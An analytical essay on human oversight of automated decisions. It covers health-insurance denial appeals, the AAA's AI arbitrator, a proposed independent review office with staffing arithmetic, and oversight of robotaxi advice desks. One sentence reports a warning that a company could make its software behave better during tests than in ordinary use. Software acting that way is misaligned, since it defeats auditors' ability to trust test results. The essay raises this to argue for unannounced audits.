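Appeals also start from a different error rate than sign-off reviews. In the experiment on manoeuvres, participants rejected 43.4% of wrong decisions and 24.7% of right ones. If a reviewer did the same with 100 appealed denials, half of them wrong, they would correct about 22 and wrongly reverse about 12, reducing total errors by roughly ten. With 100 proposed denials awaiting sign-off, five of them wrong, the same reviewer would correct about two and wrongly reverse about 23. The overrides at sign-off would do more harm than good even if a wrongful denial were four times as bad as an unnecessary approval.

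No one knows the error rate at sign-off or on appeal, but it is probably higher among appeals. A fairly good reviewer could therefore help an insurer more on appeals than at sign-off. Overrides at sign-off need stronger evidence, such as a wrong entry in the record or a missing fact that clearly changes the decision.

Hearing from the claimant could make a reviewer's decision better or worse. A patient may mention having nobody at home, which the software did not account for, or may sway the reviewer by making a good impression. None of these experiments isolates the effect of a hearing. The survey of bail judges suggests that the benefit depends on whether the reviewer listens for relevant facts.

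Even a recommendation that contains no mistake can influence the reviewer. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic recommendations. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation has less to fear if the decision turns out badly. An appeal reviewer who first reads that the software and a colleague both favoured refusal may feel similar pressure, which is a good reason to show the reviewer the evidence before the earlier answers.

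### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green's larger objection is that such policies make flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both for public review.

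The child-protection studies partly answer the objection, because they show trained staff using discretion well in real cases. But they also support Green's remedy, since it took testing to find this out. The objection is strongest against sign-off, where the clinician's name helps the insurer present a denial as a medical judgement. It is weaker against appeals, because abolishing them would leave the same software in place and remove the patient's chance to correct its errors. Even so, an insurer could cite its appeals process as proof of fairness while knowing that few patients use it.

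In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price describe the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is lawmakers' assumption that adding a person to an automated system will combine the strengths of both. The result may instead combine their weaknesses, as when a tired person trusts a machine that has missed unusual facts. New problems can also arise when control passes between them. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want the law to specify why a person is there, since correcting errors, giving reasons and taking responsibility call for different arrangements.

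The fake-review experiment is an example of the trap, but the bird experiment shows that combining human and automated judgment can still succeed. Defenders of human oversight can accept nearly all of this criticism. A remote assistant asked to identify a school bus needs a clear picture and a well-designed question, while an appeal reviewer considering new facts needs the power to obtain records. It is a mistake to expect a law that says only "a human must review" to provide for both roles.

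Andrew Keane Woods takes nearly the opposite position to Green. In *Robophobia* (2022), he argues that people are biased against machines, judge their mistakes more harshly than human ones, and prefer human decision-makers even when they perform worse. If he is right, always giving a person the last word can lead to more deaths or higher costs. The bail study and the 2024 trial of doctors both fit his argument, because the software alone did better than most of the people who were free to ignore it.

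In the mammogram experiment, people made the reverse mistake, so a general bias against machines can't be the whole explanation. People may also have good reasons for distrust that have nothing to do with machines. A patient may doubt an insurer's length-of-stay tool because the insurer chose it and saves money when its estimate is low. Evidence of the tool's accuracy from someone other than the insurer would fairly address that doubt. Where such evidence exists and a reviewer has nothing to add, Woods is right that an override is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy.

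### Whether people are owed a human decision anyway

Some defenders of human review argue that a person facing a serious refusal deserves to have another person consider the case, even if software would be right just as often.

One argument for human review is dignity. A patient who explains why she cannot go home wants someone to understand what that would mean for her, and a system that only processes her answers arguably treats her as an object to be sorted. A second argument is that a decision should rest on reasons that the decision-maker understands and would reconsider if the patient showed they were bad. The third is that someone should have to defend the decision to the patient and face consequences for making it carelessly, such as losing a medical licence, which software does not have.

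The usual objection is that human decisions often lack these qualities. Reviewers may not understand their own motives, and they can write respectable reasons for a decision they reached in some other way. Aziz Huq suggests in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. A universal right to a human decision could also increase errors. If human reviewers make 12 errors in every 100 appeals and the software makes 10, two more people per 100 get the wrong answer, and a courteous conversation does little to make up for losing needed care.

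Letting claimants choose would address much of this objection. Patients who know how often each is wrong could choose between a faster automated decision and a human one. Approvals don't need this choice, because few people would feel insulted by an automated approval of their treatment.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not support rubber-stamping, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a denial has not listened to the patient or considered any reasons. The right would also mean little while a car is moving. A pedestrian's interest is in not being hit, and whether a person or a program applies the brakes makes no moral difference to her. After a crash, however, she has a strong claim to an explanation from someone who can answer for the company.

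Research on perceived fairness supports part of the case for human decisions. Min Kyung Lee's *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions* (2018) found that people considered decisions by managers and algorithms about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but thought algorithms less fair for tasks that seemed to need human judgement, such as hiring. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that people considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than those before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret.

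Participants seemed to prefer human judges mainly because they believed humans would be more accurate and thorough. That belief could change as people learn how well the systems perform, so these experiments do not show that the preference would last. A survey also cannot determine what people are owed, because a process may feel fair even when it denies care to people who need it.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

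In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large private provider of arbitration, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties who agree to rely on documents alone. The tool took claims of up to $25,000 while it was limited to construction, according to the National Law Review. By December 2026 the AAA was also offering it for commercial disputes. Cases go to ordinary arbitration unless both sides choose the tool.

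The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page sets out how work is divided:

1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises these, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
2. The AI writes an account of the case, with a timeline and the main issues, and the parties can comment on it.
3. The AI summarises and analyses the key issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries and give feedback on the analysis.
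4. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it as needed and issues the final version.

The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says that a human always decides the outcome. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the tool as "generating an outcome" that a person then reviews. Both descriptions could be accurate. An arbitrator who forms a view of the evidence and uses the draft to save typing is making the decision, but one who only checks the draft for obvious errors may just be approving the AI's decision.

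The arbitrator has the authority, the file and relevant training, so the arrangement is far better than batch denials. But the arbitrator still sees the AI's answer before making the final decision, as in the experiments on automation bias. The AAA explained in *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025) that the software has learned from arbitrators' reasoning in past construction cases. That training may make a wrong draft sound convincing to another arbitrator. The AAA could measure the draft's influence by having some arbitrators write down a provisional result before they see it, and could publish how often final awards differ from drafts.

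Supporters emphasise how limited the experiment is. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke, in *The AI Arbitrator*, call it a practical adjustment to arbitration for a narrow group of small disputes. The AAA reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, but does not say how many cases these figures cover, and Quinn Emanuel notes that the tool had issued no awards by March 2026. Savings matter in a dispute over $20,000 because the cost of full arbitration could make a good claim not worth bringing.

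The construction lawyers Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) raised early doubts in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* about whether AI can do justice adequately and whether parties will accept it. They describe the AI as the finder of fact and law, a role the AAA says belongs to the human arbitrator. If experienced lawyers read the arrangement that way, a losing party may too, and the arbitrator's signature alone will not persuade them that a person decided the case.

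The process does better than its name suggests on the separate argument that people are owed a human decision. Parties can correct the summary of their own case before anyone rules on it, so they know how the decision-maker's file presents their arguments and are heard in that sense, even without a hearing. A named arbitrator is also answerable for the award. The process is weakest on the reasons for the award, because the parties cannot tell which ones the arbitrator would have reached without the draft.

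Two companies with lawyers can reasonably accept that in exchange for a cheaper result. The National Law Review reports that the AAA plans to expand next into disputes between insurers and the hospitals or doctors they pay. Those parties could make the same informed choice. A patient whose health plan put consent to the process in its standard terms would not be making a comparable choice, and documents alone might never show that she has nobody at home.

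## How a review office could be run

Most parts of a good review office already exist, but in different countries and programmes. For example, Medicare Advantage plans must forward the denials they uphold to an independent reviewer, and Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service can award money for distress. Abiri (2026) suggests others in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, such as a public register of appeals, their outcomes and the rule changes that follow.

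Suppose a state insurance department opened an office where human reviewers and mediators handled health insurance denials. Insurers would pay for the office but could not choose its staff or decide which cases it heard.

| Stage | In use somewhere | Still a proposal, with its author if it has one |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Patients' appeals; automatic forwarding in Medicare Advantage | Referral of cases on which equally good models disagree (Frohnapfel and colleagues); a random sample of unappealed denials |
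| File | Free access to the claim file; a fresh review | Hiding the software's answer until the reviewer has reached a provisional decision |
| Deadline | 72 hours for urgent appeals | A rule that silence does not count as a denial (Abiri) |
| Reasons | Specific reasons for each denial | A reply to every substantial point (Abiri) |
| Remedy | Payment of the disputed benefit | Reopening similar cases |
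| Onward appeal | A judge, in Medicare | None needed |
| Correction | Published data on appeals, as in New York and Medicare | A register that includes rule changes (Abiri); a duty to retest the software |

### From intake to onward appeal

The appeal form should ask which fact is wrong or missing, which document shows it, and who is at home to help the patient. Everyone then answers the same questions, no matter how well they or their chatbot can write a letter.

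The office would obtain the insurer's claim file and send the patient a copy. Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2023) explain in *Health Insurance Claim Denied?* that federal rules already require most plans to let members see this file for free. Some patients found errors in their files, but a health lawyer told the reporters that most people don't know how to get their file. An insurer may also have lost relevant records. Stewart would require companies to log automated decisions, keep the logs for three years and bear the burden of proof if evidence is missing.

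The review itself would have four steps:

1. The reviewer reads the medical records, the plan's terms and the patient's answers, without seeing the software's estimate, any AI-written summary or the first reviewer's reasons.
2. The reviewer writes a provisional decision.
3. The reviewer then reads the hidden material and may change the decision, but must record why.
4. The office sends the decision and reasons to both sides.

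The reviewer will usually know that the insurer refused, because the patient is appealing. The office can still hide how confident the software was and what the first doctor thought, much as Mello and colleagues propose for insurers' own reviewers. Showing the software's answer later keeps some of its value, since the software may have detected something the reviewer missed. The office could also use the changes reviewers make at step 3 to see how strongly the software influences each of them.

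Urgent cases would keep the 72-hour limit. If the office misses a deadline while a patient is still in a nursing facility, the insurer should continue to pay until there is a decision. For treatment that has already ended, paying interest to patients who win would be enough.

The letter should cite the plan's wording and the facts that decided the case, and state what the software recommended. Many people would be seeing such a recommendation for the first time. According to Mello and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI.

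A ruling for the patient would bind the insurer and correct the patient's record. Before ending the patient's cover again, the insurer would have to identify something that had changed since the ruling. Mrs. S, who received six termination notices, needed that protection as much as she needed a fair reviewer. Either side could appeal to a judge. Self-insured employer plans would probably need a federal version of the office, because states have little power over them.

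### How many reviewers the office needs

Suppose the insurers in the state make one million decisions a year, deny 10% of requests, and receive appeals against 12% of the denials. That is 12,000 appeals. At 45 minutes each, they take 9,000 hours, the work of six full-time reviewers who each spend 1,500 hours a year on cases. If AI-written letters raised the appeal rate to 60%, there would be 60,000 appeals and the office would need thirty reviewers.

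| Share of denials appealed | Reviewers needed at 45 minutes a case | Reviewers needed at 90 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 6 | 12 |
| 18% | 9 | 18 |
| 60% | 30 | 60 |

These figures don't include cases that nobody appealed. If the office also reviewed 5% of proposed denials, chosen because good models disagreed about them, and had two people read each of 400 randomly chosen files, it would need about three more reviewers.

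An office that kept only six reviewers while appeals rose to 60,000 a year would have nine minutes for each case. If reviewers spent 45 minutes on each instead, the office would end the year with 48,000 undecided appeals, which is four years' work. A surge in appeals could therefore lead a careful office to approve automated decisions without properly checking them, even if no one chose to lower its standards.

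At an assumed $200 an hour, thirty reviewers would cost $9 million a year, or only $9 for each of the million original decisions. The office could charge insurers a flat $150 per appeal, whoever wins. Insurers would then save money by making fewer doubtful denials, and the office would gain nothing by favouring patients. But an insurer might pay a weak $100 claim to avoid the fee, and other members would bear the cost. Charging patients instead would reduce appeals, but mostly by deterring people with little money.

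### What is known about AI-written appeals

Many people already use AI to deal with health insurance, but the available figures don't count appeals. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million ChatGPT messages a week about health insurance, including messages about comparing plans and understanding bills. In a survey by the online insurance marketplace eHealth, 34% of insured Americans had used AI to understand how health insurance works (*Among insured Americans who use artificial intelligence (AI) for medical advice*, 2026). Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of American adults use chatbots. It asked those users about eight health-related purposes, but not about insurance.

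Specialised services have made appealing cheaper. Fight Health Insurance is free and Claimable costs about $40 per appeal, according to Unell's *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (2026). According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*, Claimable's language model writes the letter using insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and the company sends it to the insurer. OpenAI gives the example of Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, who used ChatGPT to produce a literature review with citations and won approval for a treatment through arbitration. Because OpenAI chose this example, it doesn't show how often the approach works.

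Doctors are adopting similar tools. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) asked doctors about uses of AI they considered relevant to their practice. About 43% were already automating insurance pre-authorisation or expected to be by the end of the year. This automation applies to first requests, so it might reduce appeals by preventing denials over incomplete paperwork.

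The letters are good enough to make a large increase plausible. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested three commercial models on 45 scenarios that doctors had validated. The letters scored above 97% on average, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. But the models needed other data sources to supply six kinds of administrative content. The test did not measure whether an insurer would approve the requests.

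Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman rose by more than 50% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI-prepared submissions, housing reform and greater awareness of consumer rights among the causes. A similar increase would raise the office's appeal rate from 12% to 18% and require nine reviewers. The 60% figure is therefore better treated as a stress test than as a forecast.

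Longer submissions may be as hard to manage as additional ones. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity, and notes that limiting how many requests people can send is unlikely to help with complexity. British local government lawyers say that complaints that used to run to two pages are now often ten times longer, according to BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of Guardian reporting. Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that Ireland's data protection commissioners have asked people to send "something short and to the point". A review office could require this by setting a page limit for argument on its appeal form, with no limit for medical records.

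The office could also use software to sort its queue. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) suggests predicting which appeals deserve to succeed, so that wrongful denials reach a reviewer sooner. But Mello and colleagues warn that a tool that predicts success from an insurer's past behaviour can reward the insurer for continuing to refuse. It would be safer to order the queue by the harm that delay could cause and to hide any predicted outcome from the reviewer.

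### How reversals should change the system

The office needs to record the cause of each reversal, such as a wrong entry in the file, a fact the software had no input for, or a rule that contradicts the plan. A therapist's report missing from one file may have little bearing on anyone else's case, while a faulty list of codes affects everyone whose claim is rejected because of it.

A public register would let outsiders look for patterns only if its entries contained enough detail. *Reasons for and Outcomes of Medicare Part D Appeals* used Medicare's data on drug coverage appeals but could not determine whether the decisions were right, because the summaries had too little clinical information. The office's register should name the service, the insurer's criterion, the fact that decided the appeal and any software recommendation. Details of a rare illness could identify a patient, so approved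 researchers might see more than the public does.

Patients could use the register too. Unell cites a TIME example of an AI tool that reuses the wording of a California regulator that had overturned a requirement to have an X-ray before an MRI scan. Reusing the wording spreads a good argument to people who could not have found it themselves. Many letters will also contain the same winning phrases, so reviewers have to check those phrases against the medical records.

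One reversal should be enough to start an inquiry when it was caused by a rule or data error that must affect other people. When reversals depend more on individual judgement, the office needs a statistical trigger. Suppose reviewers normally reverse 30% of appeals. If 20 patients appeal denials under the same rule, about six should win, and the chance of 12 or more winning by luck is about one in 200. If 12 wins were the trigger, an insurer with 500 such rules could expect two or three to reach it by chance. That is acceptable because the office would respond only by checking a sample of cases.

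Reviewers would then spend 75 hours examining perhaps 100 unappealed denials under the rule. If more than a set share were wrong, the insurer would have to reconsider the whole group without waiting for appeals. If the Labor Department's account of UMR is right, this trigger would have started an inquiry into UMR's denials of emergency-room drug tests after about a dozen appeals.

The insurer would also have to retest the software on past cases that its developers had not used to make the repair. The test should count the errors the repair corrects and any new ones it introduces. If the software failed, the insurer would stop using it for that type of care. Mello and colleagues report that one large insurer has 1,000 AI tools, so the office could not test everything. Reversals would help it decide which tools to examine. Stewart warns that a company could make its software behave better during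 tests than in ordinary use, and recommends unannounced audits.

Training the model on reversals could make it worse for people who seldom appeal. In the following example, 30% of denials are wrong in both groups and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Patients with family help | Patients living alone |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals | 200 | 20 |
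| Reversals | 60 | 6 |
| Apparent error rate if unappealed denials count as correct | 6% | 0.6% |

A model trained on these results would treat denials of people living alone as ten times more reliable, although they are wrong just as often. Training only on appealed cases would avoid that mistake but leave just 20 examples of people living alone, who may differ from those who did not appeal.

Developers can use the random sample to correct this. If reviewers examine one in 50 unappealed denials, each of those files should count 50 times in training and each appealed case once. The sample should also include approvals. Patients appeal only refusals, so a model trained only on appeals would have no examples of unnecessary care that was approved.

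### Pay, quotas and blame

Reviewers should receive a salary, because payment per case encourages them to rush and a share of the savings gives them a reason to refuse claims. A target for reversals would also be a mistake, even one meant to help patients, because the outcome of a case could then depend on how many others the reviewer had reversed that month.

A full-time reviewer who averages 45 minutes per case can decide about 2,000 cases a year, or nine a day. The office should publish that figure and keep the average caseload per reviewer at or below it. A minimum time for every case would be less useful, since a wrong billing code may take five minutes to confirm and a disputed nursing stay may take three hours to decide.

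Staff need protection from the insurers and from the government that runs the office. A single long term would help, because a reviewer who cannot be reappointed has less reason to please anyone. Barring former reviewers from ever working for an insurer would go further but would make doctors harder to recruit, so a waiting period of a year or two seems more practical. Abiri adds that companies must not control which cases reviewers hear or what records they see. Otherwise, appeals can have impressive procedures but change very little.

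A reviewer can also serve an organisation by taking the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, a person with little control over what happened can absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

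In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone, but it also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Although Vasquez had some control, the case shows how the legal consequences can fall on one person when the causes include a company's decisions.

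The doctors who signed Cigna's batches and the agent who answered "No" in Austin are in similar positions. If Waymo dismissed the agent but kept asking the same two-part question, the next agent could make the same mistake. A review office can make blame fairer by recording how long the reviewer had, whether the file was complete and whether the reviewer could have chosen differently. Reviewers also need the right to return a case they cannot review. A reviewer who signs without opening a complete file deserves discipline, but one who misses an error in a nine-minute review mostly does not. The manager who scheduled nine minutes for that review should have to explain the decision.

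### Testing the reviewers

The most direct way for an office to test its reviewers is to plant files with known correct answers among their ordinary work. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. The planted files must include sound denials as well as wrongful ones, or a reviewer could pass by reversing everything. They should describe invented patients, so that nobody waits for care because of a test.

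A handful of planted files is too few to measure a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 wrongful denials has a measured success rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With ten files, the margin would be about 25 points. Reviewing fifty wrongful and fifty sound denials would take each reviewer 75 hours a year, or 5% of the time available for cases.

Planted files have answers that the test's designers consider clear, but many real appeals have no clear answer. For these, the office can have two reviewers decide the same file without seeing each other's answer. Their agreement shows how consistent they are, though it does not prove them right. Suppose each reviewer reverses 30% of cases and they agree 85% of the time. Two people reversing 30% at random would agree 58% of the time, so the reviewers achieved 27 of the 42 percentage points of agreement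 possible beyond chance, or about 64%.

The office should also compare how often each reviewer overrides the insurer. If it assigns cases at random, reviewers should receive a similar mix. Over 2,000 cases, chance would normally move a reviewer's rate by only about two points, so rates of 22% and 38% would mean that patients' results depended on who read their files. To judge which reviewer is more accurate, a supervisor would need to look at how both did on planted files and on the cases where they disagreed, because the override rates cannot show this. The supervisor should not simply tell them to move towards the average.

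### Two bodies for driving

A company could not run live advice to cars this way, because a car in traffic cannot wait 45 minutes. Self-driving cars need an advice desk that answers while the car is operating and a separate body that handles disputes afterwards.

| | Live advice desk | Disputes body |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The robotaxi company, under a regulator's rules | A public body independent of the company |
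| How cases arrive | Requests from cars; calls from police and firefighters | Complaints from injured people; police notices; a random sample of trips |
| Time allowed | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |
| What it can do | Answer questions, keep a car stopped, clear a road | Obtain the records, publish findings, order a retest |
| Who can check it | The disputes body | A court |

Companies already run the advice desks, and California's DMV can already demand data after a police notice. A body that could access the records, take complaints from injured people and make random checks would be new. It would not need to decide compensation. Once both sides had the same recordings, a mediator could help them settle, and a court could decide if they did not.

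The desk and the disputes body should be separate mainly because the disputes body will sometimes have to judge the desk's answers. If one office did both jobs after the Austin incident, it would be investigating its own agent and its own question. Fear of blame could also distort the live advice. An agent whose supervisor will later decide who was at fault has a reason to keep every car stopped, including one that is blocking a fire engine. The disputes body should therefore receive all the desk's logs but have no part in its staffing or live answers.

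An insurance office can staff for the average week and let a short queue form, but an advice desk for self-driving cars has to staff for its worst hour. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and an answer takes a minute, about 13 agents can keep up. If a power failure makes each car ask every five minutes, the desk needs 160. No company is likely to keep that many agents on standby, so it needs cars that can clear a junction without advice, or a rule for withdrawing them before the queue builds up.

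A desk that helps self-driving cars could adapt the tests for insurance reviewers. It could replay a recording of a school bus loading while other drivers pass it, and check whether its agents still recognise that the bus's signals are active. It could also send the same scene to two agents and compare their answers. The desk should run these tests during agents' working hours but use recorded scenes, so that a planted error never reaches a moving car.

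Neither test will find the mistakes that cars make without asking for help, which are like insurance denials that nobody appeals. To find these, the disputes body would sample the company's recordings of encounters with school buses, crossing guards and emergency vehicles, whether or not anyone had complained. One confirmed violation would start a search for similar encounters across the fleet, and the company would have to test its fix on all of them.
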